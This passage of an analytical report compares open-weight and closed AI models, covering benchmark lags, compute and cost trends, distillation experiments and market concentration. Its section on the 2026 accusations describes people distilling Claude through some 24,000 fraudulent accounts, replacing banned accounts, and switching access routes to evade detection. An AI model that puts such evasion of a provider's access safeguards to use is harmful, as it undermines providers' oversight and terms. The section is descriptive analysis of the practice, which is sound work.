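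Mozilla compared Kimi K3 with closed models skill by skill and found that the gap varied widely. K3 ranked first in a contest where developers vote on web page code without knowing which model wrote it. On Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, it scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means that graders should prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Closed models had a much larger advantage with very long documents. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, or word fragments, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. The companies that make the models ran most of these tests themselves.

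### Public and private tests

Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark and build practice tasks that closely resemble them, even if they keep the questions themselves out of the training data. This is harder to do with a private benchmark because its questions are secret.

Measuring the lag separately on each benchmark shows the difference. One procedure divides a benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a step and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps when it was released on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same steps on January 20, 2025, so each of those counts as a lag of 4.3 months. Applied to 17 benchmarks and about 110 such crossings, the procedure gives a lag around mid-2026 of 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks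 and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

Epoch AI likewise warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and their developers plausibly tune more aggressively to public ones. Closed labs also tune to public tests, but they learn where their models fail in practice from the complaints of their many paying customers. The lag may therefore be even longer on real work than on private tests, though nobody has measured this directly.

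The private figure could also be too high, for several reasons. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret avoid Chinese developers' own servers and use other hosting companies, which sometimes run open-weight models with faults that lower the scores. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped its models pass some steps early. Evaluators also tend to test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky score. The private tests also cover different skills from the public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so it is impossible to tell how much of that category's long lag comes from secrecy and how much from the difficulty of reasoning.

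These objections could lower the private figure by a month or two. They probably do not explain a difference of about four months, especially since government evaluators found that V4 Pro lagged by five to eight months on tests they chose themselves.

### Closing, steady or widening

The gap narrowed until early 2025 and has since widened. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports figures that Mozilla gathered from leading benchmarks. Closed models were 8.04 percentage points ahead in January 2024, 0.5 points ahead in August 2024 and almost level with open-weight models in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. By mid-2026 their lead had grown to 3.3 points. In the step-by-step comparison of 17 benchmarks, lags were also shortest around the release of R1 and have been longer since, on both public and private tests.

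The scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 support the same conclusion. The table below applies the stricter rule, based on point estimates, to eight prominent releases.

| Open-weight model | Release | First closed model with a higher ECI | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | o1-preview | 105 days |
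| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | o1 | 34 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | May 28, 2025 | o1 | 162 days |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 25, 2025 | o3 | 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | o3 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |

The first three lags average 57 days and the last three average 185. Each lag is uncertain by weeks or months, as the case of K2.5 shows, but noise is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

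In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 points. The later study put these figures at four months and 8 points. The change in points is weak evidence that the gap grew, because Epoch AI re-estimates all its scores as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the first study and 147 in the second, although the model had not changed. An average over nearly three years also does not show the low point in early 2025.

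Two analyses reach the opposite conclusion. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by the first half of 2026. Much of this decline depends on V3's score, which is level with that of Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. On the ECI, V3 is 6 points above Claude 3 Opus and its lag is only 105 days. The Intelligence Index uses tests hard enough for 2026 models, and models from 2023 and 2024 score so low on them that their order is partly noise, as yaroslavvb acknowledges for the oldest ones. The ECI also includes results from easier tests that distinguish between older models, so it is the better guide to the lag before 2025.

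The other dissent is *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that no single set of benchmarks suits every period, because developers master each set and everyone then moves on to new ones. They divide the history of language models into an era of early scaling, a reasoning era that began with o1-preview in September 2024, and an era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) that began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. For each era, they chose about four typical benchmarks and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, it took 4.8 months for Opus 4.5 and 6 months for GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

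Cloutier and colleagues' point about ageing benchmarks is sound, and it explains why the Intelligence Index has trouble with old models. The claimed halving of the lag is much less secure, because it rests on three eras whose boundaries and benchmarks they chose knowing the results, and the drop from 8.5 to 6 months is well short of a half. Their measure is also narrower, since it only tracks how long an open-weight model takes to match the leader from the start of the era. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. They also acknowledge the limits of their scores. Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

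The gap has shown some signs of narrowing since the middle of 2026. Mozilla found a gap of 5 ECI points on September 1, down from an average of 8 earlier in the year. AISI puts the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release, a month less than K3 had been. But September 1 was only five weeks after the release of K3, when the gap was bound to be small, and Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure from October was near the top of AISI's range. The evidence indicates that the gap narrowed until early 2025 and widened for the rest of that year. For 2026, the safest description is that it held steady, with an average lag of about four to six months on broad public measures and several months more on private tests.

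### What a few months are worth

A lag in months does not measure how much more the leader can do. Mozilla examined this using data from METR, which measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

Suppose the leader's time horizon doubles every T months, and an open-weight model is L months behind, meaning that its horizon equals the leader's from L months ago. The leader's horizon has doubled L/T times since then, so it is now 2^(L/T) times as long as the open-weight model's.

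Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months and that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, which implies that closed models have horizons 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it fails half the time on tasks of that length, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about 7 hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours. That is too generous, because the open-weight model would fail about half the time on seven-hour tasks, but the difference may well be small for tasks of an hour or two.

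The same lag would give the leader a larger advantage if progress were faster. With a doubling time of one month, a lag of 4.4 months means the leader can handle tasks about 21 times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the open-weight model could handle a working day of eight hours, the leader could handle about four working weeks. A one-month doubling time is hypothetical, but an intelligence explosion like the one Stead and Hobbs describe could produce one. The leader's advantage can therefore grow rapidly even if the lag stays constant, so people who worry about power concentration need to watch the doubling time as closely as the lag.

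Mozilla also estimated that the time horizons of open-weight models double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months and then overtake closed ones. That projection is hard to believe, because open-weight developers partly depend on copying the leaders and other measures found that the gap widened in 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla advocates open models and that its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

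Another way to judge a lag is to count the new models the leading labs release during it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the era of early scaling. A user who is four months behind today has missed at least two frontier releases, while a user with the same lag a few years ago might have missed none.

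None of these estimates includes internal use before release, and Epoch AI lists unreleased models among the reasons its estimate of the lag may be too low. Cloutier and colleagues roughly estimate how much this omits. If Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, it had the model for 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Adding 114 days to Mozilla's 4.4 months puts users of open-weight models about 8 months behind the lab's own staff. At the current doubling time, the staff's model would have a time horizon 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model's. At a doubling time of one month, it would be more than 250 times as long.

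## What lets open-weight models catch up, and what could stop it

Open-weight developers have stayed within about four to six months of the closed leaders on public tests while using far less compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

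Individual models differ by similar amounts. The table pairs three open-weight models with closed models that scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Training compute is in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and each figure is followed by Epoch AI's confidence label.

| Open-weight model (ECI) | Training compute | Closed model (ECI) | Training compute | Ratio | Released later by |
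|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update (142.2) | 4.0 × 10²⁴, confident | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | 3.3 × 10²⁵, likely | 8 | 93 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 4.2 × 10²⁴, likely | Grok 4 (147.4) | 5.0 × 10²⁶, speculative | 119 | 145 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 5.8 × 10²⁴, likely | GPT-5 (150.0) | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative | 11 | 173 days |

The figures for open-weight models are more reliable, partly because outsiders can see how large those models are. Grok 4 is an outlier, and Epoch AI thinks it is probably inefficient for its size, so roughly tenfold is a better estimate of the gap than a hundredfold. Epoch AI gives no compute figures for the closed leaders of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the ratio may have changed since. The table also leaves out experiments, which use most of the labs' compute.

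### Falling costs

Any given level of AI capability gets cheaper over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games, and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. Answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later.

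Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold on another.

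These are the costs of running a model, not of training one, but lowering them also makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In this kind of training, a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct solutions. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

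Training itself has become more efficient, according to Epoch AI's figures. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 and scored 126. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took less than a quarter of that in 2025 and scored 141. Some of the improvement comes from gpt-oss reasoning at length before it answers, which moves part of the computation from training to use.

A rough calculation suggests that falling compute requirements explain only part of the short lag. If the training compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of r each year, a follower with k times less compute than the leader reaches the leader's score after log k / log r years. Kimi K2.5 had about 11 times less compute than GPT-5. If the compute needed fell 13-fold a year, as running costs do, Moonshot should have taken about 11 months to match GPT-5's score, yet it came within two points in under six. Over those six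 months, the fall in compute requirements would have made up a factor of about 3.4, leaving another factor of 3.4 for other causes. That remainder is very uncertain, because the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative and training compute requirements may fall more slowly than running costs.

Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten closed labs less than it appears, because frontier models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model in the example above, is closed.

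### Copied methods

Some of the remainder probably comes from copying. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and once one lab has shown that something works, others work hard on it. Several labs had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

In a better documented case from biology, an academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. DeepMind had by then disclosed only the outline of its design. The team's version scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for the original.

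Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they have to work out a lot themselves. Closed labs can copy too, and more easily when a competitor publishes its methods. They also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

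These are good reasons to think that copying alone doesn't close a tenfold gap, but it may not have to if falling costs already cover a factor of about three. Shortage also pushes Chinese labs to economise. Brookings says efficiency is much more central to their research than to American labs', and gives the example of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot built to run on weights stored in only four bits each.

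### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original version of the technique, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Commercial APIs don't reveal enough for that, so outsiders have to work from the teacher's text:

1. The developer picks a skill, such as repairing software, and writes thousands or millions of prompts that call for it.
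2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards wrong and duplicate answers, sometimes with the teacher's help.
4. It fine-tunes the student to predict the saved answers, token by token.
5. It lets the student practise on further problems by reinforcement learning. The teacher can write these problems, or grade attempts that no simple program could check.

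Distillation shortens the search for good solutions by giving the student model worked examples to start from. A model that learns alone may need a great many attempts to find a solution that works. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that these gains build on one another, because a student that starts with better examples can solve harder problems during practice and so learns more from it.

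Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

### What experiments have found

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's style, and human raters found them competitive with it. But they gained little of its knowledge, and more targeted tests showed that they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the training data.

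DeepSeek got far better results in its 2025 paper on R1. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had worked through. Epoch AI compares the fine-tuned models with R1 on competition maths (AIME and MATH) and PhD-level science (GPQA). R1 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, which is not many more than the largest fine-tuned model uses.

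| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model did well on MATH but scored only slightly better than guessing on GPQA, which has four options per question. The apparent benefit of distillation therefore depends on the benchmark.

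The R1 paper also compared two copies of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, one trained by reinforcement learning alone and the other distilled from R1 by training on its answers. The reinforcement learning copy scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, while the distilled copy scored 72.6% and 62.1%. This is good evidence that a strong teacher saves a developer a lot of effort, at least on problems with checkable answers. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could see all of its reasoning, which a competitor using an API usually cannot.

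*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the disputed practice. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and the teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A control copy of the student trained only on questions and final answers. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, the student scored 0.8% before this training, the control scored 3.4%, and the distilled students scored 52% to 55%. On the harder MATH problems, the control scored 11.3% and the distilled students 12.1% to 16.3%.

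The teachers' reasoning greatly improved the student's scores on easy problems and added one to five points on hard ones. The student's starting score on GSM8K was so low that the student may have mainly learned to write out its working, and not much new mathematics. It also learned from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from the full text, which matters for labs that hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary.

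Nobody has measured how many months distillation takes off the lag. CNAS says a direct test would require training a Chinese lab's model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Analysts also have neither the base model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, but that might be because programming is easier to distil or because Chinese labs care more about it.

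Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can help a developer as much as a severalfold increase in its compute across a broad range of skills, but probably not as much as a tenfold increase. Distillation could therefore account for all of K2.5's leftover factor of 3.4. Under the earlier assumptions, K2.5 would have lagged by about eleven months without that factor, instead of under six. Eleven months is close to a worst case, because copied methods and the developer's own ideas must explain some of the factor.

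Some researchers think even this overstates the importance of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, and that distilled examples are only a convenient start. DeepSeek showed in the R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without that start, though less efficiently. Western labs pay human experts for examples through companies such as Scale and Mercor, and Chinese labs could hire their own experts. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils, but the argument is technical and public evidence supports it.

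However, cutting Chinese labs off from closed models would hurt them more than Beren expects if they use those models mainly to write and grade practice problems. Beren says the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are a good variety of such problems and reliable grading, and a strong teacher model can supply both.

### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

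Anthropic based the allegation on network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegation.

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which makes 150 to 400 billion tokens in all. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for its comparable stage of training. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but calls DeepSeek's share negligible. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, yet Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into the Qwen models. The benefit evidently depends on the model as well as the volume of data, since 4 billion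 tokens can greatly improve a model that has never learned to reason but do little for one that already reasons well.

The account counts are fairly strong evidence that somebody wanted Claude's outputs badly enough to evade a ban on Chinese customers. They are weaker evidence of who it was because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, though OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. The counts provide almost no evidence of how much better the resulting models became. Developers collect a lot of data they never use, and Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse. But the counts include only the accounts Anthropic caught.

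CNAS argues that well-run companies would be unlikely to go to such trouble if distillation didn't help them. That suggests some benefit, but it could be modest, because API access is cheap compared with a cluster of chips. The Jamestown Foundation has found Chinese research papers that describe deliberate efforts to distil the reasoning of American models. Researchers with ties to the military, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote much of the work on evading detection, so it may be weak evidence about Moonshot or MiniMax.

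The second accusation came from the US government in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable for K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. In his post, he referred to "information" that the government held, but he did not say what it was.

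China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the charge lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short time between American and Chinese releases.

Fable 5 came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and US export controls restricted it for part of that time. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but hardly in the months of work before that. The timing doesn't rule out heavy use of earlier Claude models.

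In February, Anthropic wrote that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. But in a July statement for the company, Dario Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the frontier but not level with it. Anthropic sells frontier models and wants tighter chip controls, and both claims support its case for those controls.

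A distilled model can outperform its teacher if the developer adds enough training of its own. Lambert recalls a time when Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, gives the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as another example.

### Who pays, and who publishes

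Even when training methods are cheap, a company still has to pay for the training run and then give the model away. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of over $20 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among its backers. Its annual recurring revenue was a little over $200 million, so investors are covering the cost. The $2 billion is small by frontier standards and would have covered Anthropic's compute bill for less than three weeks in the third quarter.

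Publishing weights can be good business for a company that is behind. Lambert observes that Chinese labs need momentum and name recognition, and a free model brings both. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the search company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would let outside developers improve Meta's technology and subject it to more scrutiny.

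The incentive weakens as a company's models improve and customers become willing to pay for them. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but keeps the best ones closed. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson sees a general trend towards stricter licences, with DeepSeek as an exception. Moonshot's licences fit the trend. With K2.6, Moonshot asked companies to display the model's name in any product that earned more than $20 million a month. Three months later, K3's stricter licence required large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

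One company's decision about whether to publish a model's weights can change the lag between open-weight and closed models by months. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. On Epoch AI's figures, the model scored 155.1, a level that closed models had first passed 62 days earlier. Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model that Moonshot released twelve days after Muse Spark, was 153 days behind closed models. If Meta had published the weights, the lag that spring would have been about three months shorter, even though no developer's ability to build models would have changed.

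### What could widen the gap

Chips are the most obvious constraint on Chinese developers. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. The gap in new production is much wider. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI.

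Chinese labs have made up part of the difference by renting American chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects its major releases to be a year or more apart, twice the present interval, if it loses this access entirely.

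Lengthening the time between releases from six months to twelve would add about three months to the average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, because the lag grows by a day every day between releases. Other developers' releases could offset some of that increase. Moonshot also has a reason to let it be known that the rule will hurt, and the rule is too new for anyone to have seen its effects.

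Tighter chip controls also make distillation more attractive. A lab that buys answers from a closed model is in effect using its rival's chips, and Lambert considers this far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of them. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips too. Both are partly right, because a developer can buy the training examples but still has to run the reinforcement learning on its own hardware.

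Faster progress at the frontier is harder to assess. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, showed how well the company's successive base models predict unseen text from its own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

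These figures come from one company and one kind of text, and they don't show whether open-weight developers have sped up too. The advance may spread slowly. A competitor can learn a good deal about a model's reasoning from its answers, but much less about how the lab prepared its data or designed its first phase of training. Some improvements also give larger benefits to those with more compute. Epoch AI cites the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example.

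OpenAI thinks AI could bring many more such advances as early as 2027. That would favour closed labs, which have better models for this work and more chips to run them on. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from automating research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Open-weight developers can also automate research, and MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

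Closed labs could also prevent other developers from training on their strongest models' outputs by keeping those models for themselves or for chosen customers. That would cost them revenue, and Lambert doesn't expect any leading lab to withdraw its API soon.

### Reasons to expect more catching up

Distillation will be difficult to stop while labs sell access to good models. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account Anthropic banned. Lambert considers a complete block almost impossible. A block would also have to work against every developer, because once one open-weight model has a skill, other developers can train on that model's outputs without fraudulent accounts. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

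Secrecy has not protected earlier breakthroughs for long either. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with an advance and its rivals then work out what it did. The reasoning models are the best test of this, since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and still had competitors within months. An advance in pretraining might stay secret longer, but the people who made it can take what they know to another employer.

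Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and considers the longer term uncertain because China may get more chips abroad or learn to make enough of its own. But chip controls do not restrict American companies that publish weights. Amazon has more computing capacity than any Chinese developer could rent, yet its first open-weight model was still about six months behind in December 2026. Amazon could probably do better if it used its best hardware and researchers to build a model that it gives away.

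## Economic models and market data: does catching up spread power?

Open-weight models that stay a few months behind the leaders give customers an alternative to the frontier labs. This alternative weakens a lab's hold over customers if it does their work well enough and they can afford to run it. Whether it spreads power more widely also depends on who supplies it and whose chips it runs on.

### Why the market favours a few developers

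In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) distinguish the fixed costs of training a model and adapting it to particular uses from the much lower cost of running it. Suppose training costs $1 billion, running the model costs $1 per million tokens, and customers want a billion batches of a million tokens each. A single developer serving them all would spend an average of $2 per batch. If four developers each trained an equally good model and divided the customers evenly, the average would be $5. A developer with a larger market share can therefore afford to charge a lower price. The same model can also check computer code and edit magazine articles, so a developer can spread its training costs over many industries.

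If training costs grow faster than the market, fewer developers can recover them. In the extreme case the market becomes a natural monopoly, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Demand has grown too. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, 3.2 times as much as the year before. The two growth rates cover different periods, and the second includes applications built on top of the models, so they show only that costs have not obviously grown faster than demand.

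When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Korinek and Vipra warn that online platforms went through a similar phase. Many companies lost money for years, until a few survivors could charge what they liked. Those survivors benefited because their platforms became more useful as more people joined, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But customers' habits and usage data still favour the leader, and a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster.

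### How a free substitute caps the leader's price

Suppose a customer values a finished task at $10 if the leader's model does it and at $8 if an open-weight model does it. A hosting company charges $1 to run the open-weight model, which leaves the customer $7 better off. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge no more than $3. As a formula, its highest price is

p = V(leader) − [V(open) − c]

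where V is what the customer thinks each model's work is worth and c is the price of hosting. If the open-weight model improves until its work is worth $9.50, the cap falls to $1.50. Without any rival, the leader could charge up to $10.

The cap no longer applies when no open-weight model can do the task. A model that gets the task wrong is worth nothing to the customer, however low its hosting price, so the leader can again charge up to $10 unless another closed lab's model can do it too.

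Customers with such tasks may still benefit indirectly if the leader has to charge everyone the same price. Suppose the leader has 100 customers, each with one task that costs $1 to run, and ten of them have tasks that only its model can do. It makes a profit of $200 by charging everyone $3 and only $90 by charging those ten $10, so it will choose the lower price. With forty such customers, the high price brings in a profit of $360, so the leader will raise its price and leave the ordinary work to the open-weight model. In practice, labs can avoid this choice by selling a cheap model for ordinary work and an expensive one for hard work.

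In the same example, at a price of $3, a customer with an ordinary task loses nothing if the leader refuses to serve them, because the open-weight model leaves them just as well off. A customer with a task that only the leader's model can do loses $7. Open-weight models therefore remove most of the leader's leverage over ordinary work but none of its leverage over the hardest work.

Many customers seem to want the best model for programming. Tully and colleagues describe buyers of coding tools as fairly indifferent to price and willing to pay for performance. They estimate that Anthropic has 54% of that market and 40% of business use of models overall.

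A tight cap also leaves the leader with less money to cover the cost of training. In the example, it earns $2 towards that cost on each ordinary task, where a monopolist would earn $9. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* summarises theoretical work in which rivals benefit from what an open model reveals, which can reduce investment and welfare. If open-weight developers depend on the leader's advances, as distillation suggests they partly do, they could slow their own progress by reducing the leader's investment.

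Actual prices fit the theory in part. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach many companies' models through one interface. In the summer of 2025, the usage-weighted average price was $0.23 per million tokens for open-weight models and $1.86 for closed ones. Sixteen hosts competed to serve DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five providers offered Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

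Nagle and Yue think cheap open-weight models probably hold down closed models' prices, though they cannot rule out other explanations. Closed labs also compete with one another, and these data do not separate that effect from the effect of open-weight models. More recent list prices show a smaller gap between open and closed models near the frontier. By Mozilla's figures, Kimi K3 was two points behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index in the summer of 2026 and cost 30% as much. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such rise Mozilla recorded for an open-weight developer. Other hosts can undercut DeepSeek on any model whose weights it has published if their own costs are low enough.

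### Twenty developers, two countries

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal-sized companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

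The answer for AI depends on what one counts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index at several stages of the supply chain. The table adds an index for business customers, calculated from the shares Tully and colleagues report, and others calculated from Akimitsu's figures.

| What is counted | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 developers |
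| OpenRouter use, by provider | July 20, 2026 | 1,149 | 9 providers |
| Cloud services, by company | 2025 | 1,410 | 7 companies |
| US business use of model APIs | November 2025 | at least 2,770 | 3.6 companies |
| Models released, by country | 2025 | at least 4,040 | 2.5 countries |
| Models released, by country | January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 countries |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 companies |
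| AI processors | 2025 | at least 7,400 | 1.4 companies |
| Advanced chip packaging | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 companies |

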